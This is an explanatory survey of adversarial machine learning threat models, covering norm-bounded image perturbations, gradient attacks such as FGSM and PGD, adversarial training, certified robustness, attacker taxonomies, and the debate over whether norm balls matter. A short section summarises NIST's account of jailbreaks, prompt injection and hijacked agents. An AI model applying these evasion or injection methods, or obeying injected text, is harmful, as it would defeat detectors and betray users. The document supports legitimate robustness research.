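# Threat models in adversarial machine learning and the dispute over norm-bounded perturbations

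## Adversarial examples, norm-bounded perturbations and threat models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learned models behave when someone tries to make them fail. It centers on adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has designed to make a model err, such as a malicious file padded to get past a scanner or a photograph altered so that a program mislabels it. Whether a model is robust to such inputs depends on what the attacker may do, so researchers state a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the threat model that has dominated image recognition research, the attacker starts with an image that the model classifies correctly and may change it only by a small amount, as measured by a mathematical norm. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether this threat model deserves so much attention.

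### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. It receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel's intensity in each colour channel. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity). A neural network uses these numbers to compute a probability for every label and returns the most probable one. Developers train the network using a loss, which is a score for how wrong it is on an example whose correct label they know. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01.

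Developers train a network with gradients. They compute how the loss would change if each of the network's internal parameters moved slightly, then move the parameters in the direction that lowers it. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and instead compute how the loss would change if each of the image's 3,072 values moved slightly. The result, called the input gradient, is another list of 3,072 numbers, and the attacker uses each one to decide whether to raise or lower the corresponding value. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who takes a picture of an airplane, finds the direction in which the probability of "cat" rises, and changes the picture slightly in that direction.

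Two papers of 2013 showed how little pushing it takes. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on image-recognition networks. They started from an image $x$, picked a wrong label $t$, and searched for a nearby image $x'$ to which the network would give that label, by minimising

$$c\,\|x - x'\|_2^2 + L(x', t)$$

with all pixel values kept in their legal range. The first term is the squared size of the change, the second is small when the network favours the wrong label, and the search adjusts the constant $c$ to find the smallest change that works. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, people could not tell the results from the originals. Nor were these errors quirks of a single network, since the same change could also fool another network that had learned from a different part of the data.

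*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) approached the problem from computer security. It set a maximum distance between the altered sample and the original, then used gradient descent to lower the classifier's score for "malicious", moving the sample back within the limit whenever a step exceeded it. In a test on handwritten digits, a linear classifier mistook a 3 for a 7 after changes that summed to at most 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5% of the largest total possible on an image of 784 pixels. The more serious application was malware in PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in a file's structure, and an attacker can add any number of objects to a PDF but cannot easily delete them without breaking the file. Adding five to ten keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who did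 not know the detector's internals did almost as well by training a substitute on 100 sample files labelled by the detector. A later survey, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), credits this work with the first demonstration that non-linear malware detectors can fail in the same way.

In the PDF experiments, plain gradient descent did badly against neural networks. Their score is almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the gradient gave the attacker no direction to move in. But the networks were still easy to fool, and the attack worked again when Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew each sample towards known legitimate files.

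"Distance" also means different things in the two papers. For Biggio and colleagues, it should reflect the attacker's effort, which varies by application. In the image work, it stood for what a person would notice. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and much of the later argument is about which of the two a norm is supposed to capture, if either.

### Norms, balls and budgets

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the definitions that most papers on images use. Write the change as $v = x' - x$, with one entry for each of the $n$ input values. Its $L_p$ norm is

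$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 2$ this is ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates, and the limit, L-infinity, is the size of the largest single change. L0 counts how many values changed (on colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels) and is called a norm, although it does not strictly meet the definition. The norm ball around $x$ is the set of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The attacker's budget is $\epsilon$, and a norm-bounded perturbation is a change that keeps the input inside the ball.

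A common benchmark for this work is CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, and a common budget on it is 8/255 in L-infinity. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every one of the 3,072 values by up to eight steps. If she uses the whole allowance, the Euclidean length of her change is

$$\sqrt{3072 \times (8/255)^2} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74.$$

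Now suppose that she changes only one pixel, from black to white. Three values change by 1 each, so the length is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. An L2 budget of 1.74 therefore allows both a faint change spread over the whole image and a single obvious dot. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows the faint change but rules out the dot, which is about 32 times over the limit. An L0 budget of one pixel allows the dot but rules out the faint change, which alters all 1,024 pixels. A claim that a model is "robust to small perturbations" can therefore be tested only if it specifies a norm and an $\epsilon$.

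*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why small perturbations can have a large effect. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. To raise the resulting score, an attacker with an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ increases every value whose weight is positive and decreases every value whose weight is negative, each by $\epsilon$. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. With $n = 3072$, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of eight steps out of 255 ($\epsilon = 8/255$), the score rises by 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the score by about 0.017.

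Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step,

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\nabla_x L$ the input gradient. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 made one of their networks err on 89.4% of the altered images.

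### The attacker's problem and robust accuracy

The single step is a rough answer to an exact question. Within the norm ball, which input gives the model the highest loss? Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write the attacker's problem as

$$x^{adv} = \underset{x' :\ \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ L(x', y).$$

For a neural network nobody can usually solve this exactly, because the loss rises and falls irregularly across the ball. Random testing is no substitute for solving it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion cases, whereas an attacker needs only the one case and goes looking for it. In practice researchers run some attack $A$, which returns one input from the ball, and count how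 often the model survives. Over $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and with $C(x)$ for the label that the model returns, the measured robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(A(x_i)) = y_i\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 if it does not. The quantity people actually want is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x' :\ \|x' - x_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x') = y_i\,\big],$$

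which credits the model with an input only if every point in the ball around it gets the correct label.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound is loose when the attack is weak. If the attack finds an error, the ball contains one, and the input counts as 0 in both formulas. If the attack finds none, the input counts as 1 in the first formula, even though the ball may contain an error that the attack missed.

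The strength of the attack has a large effect on measured accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that one CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The network and the ball stayed the same, and only the search improved. These figures therefore give only an upper bound of 45.8% on the true robust accuracy.

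The bound is sometimes worthless. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities output by a first, and early tests suggested that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks, which succeeded every time. A thought experiment from OpenAI shows how this can happen. If a model returns only its top label, a tiny change to the image usually leaves the output unchanged. The gradient vanishes and attacks that rely on it fail, but the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. An attacker can train a smooth copy of the model, find adversarial images for the copy, and use them against the original. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence, and consider tests without them of very limited use.

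### Adversarial training and certified robustness

Adversarial training puts attacked inputs into the training itself. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version, in which half of the training loss came from clean digits and half from digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, and the error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. (Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more.) Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form, a min-max objective over the network's parameters $\theta$:

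$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem again, and the outer minimum is the search for parameters that keep the loss low under attack. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner part with projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the ball, then repeatedly moves every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss and returns any value that has left the ball to its edge. On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 (out of 255) within the budget of 8, and then updated the parameters on the attacked images. The repetition matters because, at large budgets, networks trained against the one-step attack had no resistance to the longer one. Accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training.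 The method does not prove that a network is robust. The attack kept ending at nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starting points, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

Certified robustness means proving that a model's answer is constant throughout a stated norm ball, whatever attack is used. The best-known method at the scale of ImageNet is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, runs any chosen classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose that the leading label has probability $p$ under this noise, with $p$ above one half. Moving the input by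 a distance $r$ shifts the noisy copies by the same distance, which in the worst case lowers that probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label therefore keeps its majority as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.84$, the certified radius is about 0.5. Since $p$ has to be estimated by sampling, the guarantee has a small, stated chance of error. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet against L2 changes below 0.5. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the smoothed model's true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound.

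A proof of robustness within one ball guarantees nothing outside it. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only L2 balls, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains, and these can be very small. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, an L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over all the pixel values changes each by about a third of one level on the 0 to 255 scale.

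### The broad and the narrow definition

The broad definition of an adversarial example, an input designed by an attacker to cause a mistake, comes from a 2017 OpenAI post. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and stress that the input only has to come from an adversary. Much of the literature has used the term more narrowly, for a small change to an input $x$ that the model handles correctly. In the formal version given by Carlini and colleagues, $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ for some distance measure $D$. This definition assumes that changes that are small under $D$ don't alter the correct label.

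Hidden voice commands are recordings that a speech recogniser interprets as instructions but people hear as unintelligible sound. They meet the broad definition of an adversarial example, but Carlini and Wagner remark that, strictly speaking, they are not adversarial examples because they do not resemble any original input.

Researchers disagree over whether robustness to norm-bounded perturbations supports any claim about security against real attackers, who seldom have to keep their changes small, or only a claim about a well-defined mathematical test. They also disagree about what to do if it is only a test. One option is to define attacks by meaning or appearance instead, and another is to keep training on norm-bounded perturbations for the features this training produces.

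## How attackers are classified by goal, knowledge and capability

Computer security researchers were classifying attacks on learning systems well before the image papers of 2013. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used the example of an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. They reserved the word "attack" for attempts against the detector itself, as distinct from intrusions into the computers behind it. They classified attacks along three axes, which they called influence, security violation and specificity.

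### Influence, security violation and specificity

Influence describes whether the attacker can affect the training data. In a causative attack, which most later papers call poisoning, the attacker has some control over that data. In an exploratory attack, she doesn't interfere with training but looks for weaknesses in the finished system, for instance by probing it until an intrusion gets through.

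The security violation axis describes the kind of damage. An integrity attack makes the detector pass intrusions as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes unusable. Specificity ranges from attackers who need one particular intrusion to pass to those who will accept any. Corrupting the training data so that the detector overlooks one known exploit, for example, is a causative, targeted integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues included no axis for knowledge because they followed the security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm.

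Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy as a further violation, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to infer confidential information about its users or training data. They also wrote the contest down as a game:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$.
2. The attacker, who may know $H$, chooses a procedure $A^{(train)}$ for corrupting the training data and a procedure $A^{(eval)}$ for corrupting the data that the system will later have to label.
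3. The defender runs $H$ on the corrupted training data and obtains a classifier $f$.
4. The classifier labels the corrupted evaluation data, and the players compare its answers with the correct ones.

In an exploratory attack $A^{(train)}$ drops out. Adversarial examples, in the broad sense, are what $A^{(eval)}$ produces.

Huang and colleagues applied their categories to SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. They observed that real spammers mostly mount exploratory integrity attacks, disguising the telltale words or padding the message with innocent ones. Their own attack was causative and aimed at availability. They sent the filter messages containing an entire dictionary. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and began to remove legitimate mail. A user who loses legitimate mail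 will probably switch the filter off and then see all the advertisements. A spammer with one commercial aim can therefore use attacks that differ on two of the axes. The axes classify the damage to the learning system, so the attacker's reason for wanting it has to be described separately.

They also distinguished two ways of limiting an attacker. In an insertion model, she controls a few data points completely, like a spammer who can write anything but can send only a limited number of messages. In an alteration model, she can change every data point, but only to a limited degree. Huang and colleagues used the alteration model for a detector of unusual traffic on a backbone network because the links already carried other people's traffic and had a maximum capacity, and the attacker wanted to stay unnoticed. Even so, an attacker who could see only the link she was using increased the share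 of her later attacks that the detector missed from 3.67% to 28% by raising average traffic by 10% during training.

The norm ball is also an alteration model, applied at test time. In the network case, the application set the limit, and much of the later dispute is about whether applications give a comparable basis for $\epsilon$.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A framework that Biggio and two colleagues published in 2014 put the attacker's knowledge on the same footing as her goal and capability. In 2018 Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, restated it as a single optimisation problem:

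$$D_c^{\star} \in \underset{D_c' \in \Phi(D_c)}{\arg\max}\ \mathcal{A}(D_c', \theta).$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of samples the attacker starts with, and her capability is represented by $\Phi(D_c)$, the set of everything she can turn them into. Her knowledge is $\theta$. The function $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well the altered samples serve her goal, given what she knows. The attacker's problem on images is the special case in which she starts with one image, $\Phi(D_c)$ is the norm ball around it, $\mathcal{A}$ is the model's loss and $\theta$ is complete.

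Knowledge has four components in this scheme: the training data, the features the system uses, the learning algorithm, and the parameters it has learned. A white-box attacker has all four, which is the worst case for the defender. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but has neither the data nor the parameters, so she collects similar data and trains a surrogate to attack in place of the original. Biggio and Roli accept the term black-box for an attacker who can only send queries, but they doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the system. For example, padding a malicious program with code that never runs will not fool a detector that analyzes programs as they run, so the attacker has to know, or find out, at least what kind of features the detector uses.

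Biggio and Roli kept the older axes for classifying an attacker's goal and added error specificity, which is whether the attacker needs one particular wrong label or will accept any. This addition led to confusion over the word "targeted". Papernot and colleagues, whose taxonomy Gilmer and colleagues adopt and extend, call an attack targeted if the model must give a chosen wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. For Barreno and colleagues, a targeted attacker cares which input the system gets wrong. The two properties are independent, so an attacker who wants one particular photograph of a cat to be labelled anything except "cat" is targeted in Barreno's sense and untargeted in Papernot's. Biggio and Roli therefore kept the older meaning of "targeted" and used "error-specific" for the newer one, but papers on image classifiers usually follow Papernot.

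According to Gilmer and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues' other axis is whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access. A threat model can further restrict a black-box attacker by limiting how many labels she may request.

If capability is treated as a limit, defences should be tested against attacks that use all of it. An attacker who may change an input by up to $d_{max}$ has no reason to stop just past the boundary between two classes. She will use the whole allowance to widen the gap between the score of a wrong label and the score of the right one. Several defences that had withstood minimal changes failed against such attacks. Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that would alter a label, and many readers concluded that adversarial changes ought to be as small as possible. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. The smallest change is still a good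 measure of how sensitive a model is.

For the same reason, Biggio and Roli want evaluators to report accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets. Their example is the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had been trained to recognise 28 household objects. One defence rejected any input whose internal features lay far from those of the training data. This helped against small perturbations, but with a larger budget the attacker could give an image the internal features of the target class even though it still looked nothing like that class. A test at one small budget would have made the defence look much better than it was.

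### The attacker's action space

In Biggio and Roli's formula, $\Phi$ can be any set of modifications, and the analyst has to define it for each application. Gilmer and colleagues proposed five ways to define it, which they call action spaces.

| Action space | Where the input comes from | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random draw from the data, which she does not choose | Nobody may be able to tell the altered input from the original |
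| Content-preserving perturbation | A random draw from the data, which she does not choose | The content must survive, so a photograph of a given person must still clearly show that person |
| Non-suspicious input | She produces it herself | It must look to people like a real input |
| Content-constrained input | She produces it herself | It must carry some payload, such as a picture of a cat (any cat) or malware that still works |
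| Unconstrained input | She produces it herself | Nothing |

The list runs roughly from the most restricted attacker to the least, but the middle categories are not strictly ordered. An attacker who has to deliver a message can cover an advertisement in random noise, even though the result looks suspicious. One who has to avoid suspicion can use a harmless-looking holiday photograph, which may carry no payload at all. Neither can do everything the other can, so a defence against one does not automatically cover the other. The role of human perception also varies across the list. It may not matter at all for malware, because the program only has to run.

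The middle column of the table shows who picks the starting input, which earlier taxonomies had mostly left in the background. The term "perturbation" assumes that there is a starting input to perturb. Gilmer and colleagues consider a person who disguises her face to fool a camera. Her undisguised face matters as a starting point only if the defender saw it before she put on the disguise. Otherwise nobody can compare the two, and how different they look has no bearing on security. Gilmer and colleagues treat physical limits, such as what a person can do with makeup, as a separate matter that can restrict an attacker in any row of the table.

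Gilmer and colleagues then ask who moves first. If the attacker does, using a method that ignores the defender's model, her inputs follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them or train a detector to recognise them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can tailor her inputs to the finished model and its detector, so there is no fixed distribution to learn. A detector can therefore be useful when the attacker moves first and worthless when the defender does. Carlini and Wagner broke many published detectors by moving second. Gilmer and colleagues think some of this cycle of proposal and refutation might have been avoided if each paper had specified the order of moves. A reactive defence only has to handle attacks already seen, while a proactive defence has to anticipate new ones.

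Finally, threat models differ in whether the game repeats. A defender who can retrain after each round has more options than one with a single fixed model, and if the rounds come quickly, the amount of computation each side needs starts to matter.

### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy intended to give machine learning and security specialists a common vocabulary. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

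For predictive systems, which include classifiers, the main classes are evasion (at test time), poisoning (at training time) and attacks on privacy. The attacker's goals are still classified under availability, integrity and privacy, but availability has become broader. For Barreno and colleagues, an attack on availability meant a flood of wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues include anything that denies other users timely access, such as queries that drive up a model's energy use and response time. They list six capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the test data, the model and its source code, and a fifth is the ability to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, since it describes a poisoner who cannot choose the labels on the samples she plants. "Targeted" also still has two meanings. In their section on evasion it refers to the label the attacker wants,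 and in their section on poisoning it refers to the particular samples she wants misclassified.

The scheme has no equivalent of Gilmer and colleagues' action spaces. Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion as modifying test samples to create adversarial examples that resemble the originals, for instance by some distance measure. They add that attacks on text must respect meaning and that attacks on malware detectors must respect what the program does. The narrow definition of an adversarial example is now part of the official vocabulary, but it does not fit every attack they classify as evasion. They include the early attacks on spam filters, and a spammer who writes a message from scratch has no original for it to resemble.

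Attackers of generative systems, which produce text, images or other content, can have a fourth goal, called misuse enablement. This means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs, usually with a jailbreak. The attacker's possible capabilities are control of training data, control of the model, query access, and a new one, resource control, which is the ability to edit material that the system will read, such as a web page. Resource control makes prompt injection possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user. None of these attacks requires an original input or a measure of distance from it.

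Vassilev and colleagues define an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on its outputs, for example by calling a function, and feeds the results into the next prompt. They do not give agents separate attack classes. Agents are open to the same attacks as other generative systems, but the consequences are worse, since someone who hijacks an agent may be able to run code or steal data through its tools. They say security research on agents is at an early stage.

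### A spammer and a norm-bounded attacker on the same axes

We can compare a spammer who wants advertisements to reach as many inboxes as possible with the attacker in most papers on robust image classification.

| Axis | Spammer against a filter | Standard norm-bounded attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Security violation | Integrity: spam gets through | Integrity, loosely: any wrong label counts |
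| Specificity (which inputs) | Indiscriminate: any message, any inbox | Each given image in turn, with results averaged |
| Error | "Not spam" | Any wrong label, or sometimes a chosen one |
| Knowledge | Partial | Usually white-box |
| Action space | Content-constrained | A norm ball, closest to indistinguishable perturbation |
| Starting input | None needed | A random draw from the data |
| Who moves first | Each side answers the other | The defender, though often left unstated |
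| Repetition | Repeated | Usually a single round |

In NIST's terms, the spammer's attack is evasion, which requires control of test data. Huang and colleagues note that she can write any text but cannot fully determine the route a message takes or alter the information that mail relays add on the way. Her knowledge depends on the filter. The code of SpamBayes is public but the recipient's mail is private, so she is a gray-box attacker who has to work with surrogate data. The error she wants to cause also has to be specified, because SpamBayes labels mail as spam, unsure or ham (legitimate mail), and it is easier to get spam labeled "unsure" than "ham".

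Biggio and Roli describe how spammers and defenders repeatedly adapted to each other. Around 2005, spammers began putting their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distortions websites use to keep out spam bots, and defenders trained classifiers on visual features. A filter's security cannot be judged from any single round of this contest.

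Gilmer and colleagues found that a common set of rules for the norm-bounded attacker fitted more than fifty papers. Many of the papers had not stated these rules clearly, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred them from the papers' test procedures. Papers that proposed detectors or black-box defences were often unclear about who moves first. In those cases, Gilmer and colleagues assumed a proactive defence because that seemed to be the more common intention.

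The entry for security violation is imprecise because a benchmark such as CIFAR-10 has no harmful class. Barreno's distinction between letting an intrusion pass and raising a false alarm therefore does not apply. Mistaking a cat for a dog affects the score as much as mistaking a truck for a ship, so the score cannot be used to identify which errors would help anyone.

The meaning of a robustness figure depends most on whether the attacker can choose the starting input. Robust accuracy is an average over random draws, so it describes an attacker who must use the image she is given. Suppose that a model's true robust accuracy is 99%. That attacker succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who can pick from 500 independently drawn images, and needs only one that works, succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%, against the same model and within the same norm ball. A spammer is like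 the second attacker, since she can discard any message that the filter catches and write another.

Many papers also assumed that the attacker must be stealthy, without specifying who the observer would be. Whether an observer notices a change depends on how long she has to look and whether she has a reason to search for differences.

Specifying the attacker's goal and knowledge helps check the standard tests for errors. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a model cannot truly be more robust against the white-box attacker. Nor can it be more robust against an attacker who accepts any wrong label than against one who needs a particular label. Gilmer and colleagues found papers that reported such reversals, which they call hardness inversion. The most likely explanation is that the nominally stronger attack used a poor search method that got stuck.

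The norm ball fits none of the five action spaces well. Some changes that people can hardly see lie far outside it, and as $\epsilon$ grows it includes obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues attribute the poor fit to weak motivation for the norm ball rather than a gap in their taxonomy. They criticise only papers that cite security as the reason for studying small perturbations, and exempt work with other aims, such as improving how well a model generalises.

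## The case for norm-bounded perturbations as a research problem

Few defenders of the norm ball claim that real attackers stay inside it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, told a workshop of security researchers that norm-bounded perturbations were "not relevant for most practical purposes", and he co-authored Gilmer and colleagues' critique. He still thought the problem worth studying, and his first reason was a difficulty of measurement.

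### Labels for inputs outside the dataset

An attacker can send a classifier inputs that appear in no dataset, so researchers want to know how it behaves on them. To score its answers, they need correct labels, which for photographs come from people. Having people label every attack image is slow and expensive, and it would be unworkable in adversarial training, where each parameter update needs a new batch of attacked images.

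The norm ball avoids the need for a person to label each perturbed image by assuming that any point close enough to a labelled image has the same label. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 settings (fewer if it is already near zero or full intensity). This gives about $17^{3072}$, or $10^{3780}$, images that a computer can score without further human labelling.

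If the norm ball is used to supply labels for perturbed images, $\epsilon$ should be as large as possible without changing the class. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that perturbations should be too small to see. He would prefer to test on every possible input, but there is no way to label them all. On this reading, the norm measures how far from a labelled image the label can still be trusted, rather than the attacker's effort or what a person would notice.

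He used the same criterion to choose between norms. On MNIST he looked for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He then compared those distances with the size of a change that leaves the class alone, namely random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel of a 4. (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.)

| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
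| Closest pair from different classes, under each norm | 63 | 19.9 | 2.83 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

Under L0, L1 and L2, the noisy 4 is farther from the original 4 than some digits are from a digit of another class. Only L-infinity puts the noisy 4 closer, because it prevents the attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels, which could erase a stroke or draw a new one. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 do better in other examples, so his advice is mainly against L2. He also limits the case for L-infinity to recognising objects in images.

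The table also sets an upper limit on the budget. If two digits of different classes are 0.76 apart in L-infinity, the image halfway between them is 0.38 from each, so any budget of 0.38 or more gives that image two labels. The assumption must therefore fail at 0.38, and it may fail at smaller budgets, since some researchers have found much smaller changes that alter the correct answer.

### Goodfellow's toy game

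Goodfellow called the norm ball a "toy game" and the drosophila of adversarial machine learning, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He valued the game because its rules were clear enough to state in a sentence and it was hard enough that defenders still could not win after years of trying. But he insisted that such games were tools for basic research, not models of real security. A real attacker can send unusual inputs, such as a stop sign with stickers on it, and can
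 send the same input repeatedly once it has caused a mistake.

He hoped that some simple idea would solve the game and also work on inputs that are hard to label. He meant the ball to be a sample of the much larger space outside the dataset. By 2018 he was calling the outcome disappointing. The best results, both empirical and certified, came from directly optimising performance inside the ball, and these defences did not generalise beyond it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had withstood months of public attacks in the L-infinity ball, but an attacker could break it by switching to L1.

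This is a serious problem for Goodfellow's toy game. Results on a sample are evidence about the rest of the space only if the method has not been fitted to that sample, and adversarial training fits the network to the norm ball. Goodfellow drew the same lesson and wanted more work on indirect methods, because methods that never optimise against a particular attack seemed more likely to generalise. One example is label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of its answers. He also asked for attack models other than norm balls.

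Another reason to study norm-bounded perturbations applies even if nobody would ever mount the attack. Carlini and colleagues list measuring progress towards human-level abilities among the reasons for studying robustness. Some classifiers beat people on ordinary test images, yet a small perturbation can reduce them to random guessing, far below what even an uninformed person would score. This gap suggests that the classifiers reach their answers in a different way from people. People may not be wholly immune, since there is some evidence that adversarial images can mislead them when their time is limited.

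### The necessity argument

Carlini and colleagues, who include Goodfellow and Mądry, also think that a model that is not robust to norm-bounded perturbations will "almost certainly" not be robust against a realistic attacker. They concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and that robustness within it does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models.

The argument is one of set inclusion. Let $B(x)$ be the norm ball around an image $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the set of inputs that a real attacker could use when she starts from $x$. Write $C(x')$ for the model's answer and $c(x')$ for the correct one. If $B(x) \subseteq R(x)$, then

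$$\exists\, x' \in B(x):\ C(x') \neq c(x') \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \exists\, x' \in R(x):\ C(x') \neq c(x').$$

The first premise is that the attacker can reach every point in the ball. The second is that every point $x'$ in the ball has the same true label as the original input $x$, so $c(x') = c(x)$. Without this second premise, a researcher who sees the model's answer change cannot tell whether the model made an error or correctly classified an image that now shows something else.

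Averaged over a test set, the two premises give a chain of inequalities:

$$\text{accuracy over } R \ \le\ \text{accuracy over } B \ \le\ \text{measured robust accuracy}.$$

If a model's accuracy is 75% under attacks restricted to the norm ball $B$, a real attacker who must start from randomly drawn images can make it fail on at least 25% of them. A high score does not set an upper limit on that attacker's success rate, and neither does a certificate, because it covers only perturbations in $B$.

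The argument assumes that the attacker can make every perturbation in the norm ball. Someone who uploads an image file can do this, because she can set its pixels as she likes. Carlini and colleagues point out that research often takes this kind of access for granted, and that in malware detection or language modelling an attacker may struggle to control the features the model uses. How often attackers on deployed systems have such access is an empirical question. An attacker who can make only some of the perturbations needs just one that causes an error, so the conclusion can still hold when the assumption is false, but it is no longer guaranteed.

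The inclusion also covers only what the attacker can do, not what she knows or wants. The standard test gives her complete knowledge of the model and counts any wrong label as a success. It can establish that an error exists within a real attacker's reach, but whether she could find it with a limited number of queries, or would gain anything from it, depends on the application.

So the argument is a good reason to use the norm ball as a test that models should have to pass. Carlini and colleagues go further and call work on solving robustness in the ball "a useful exercise". That conclusion requires progress inside the ball to also help outside it, and Goodfellow had been disappointed on that point the year before.

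### Falsifiable claims and broken defences

Fixed rules also make it possible to show that a claim is wrong. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claimed defence is often either unfalsifiable or trivially easy to falsify. If "robust" has no stated limits, a critic can refute the claim by replacing the whole image, or the defender can dismiss every counterexample as a kind of attack the defence was not meant to stop. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to the same rules. If a defence claims robustness to L2 changes of at most 1.5, an attack that succeeds within an L-infinity budget of 0.1 but exceeds the L2 limit does not break the defence, though it may be important research.

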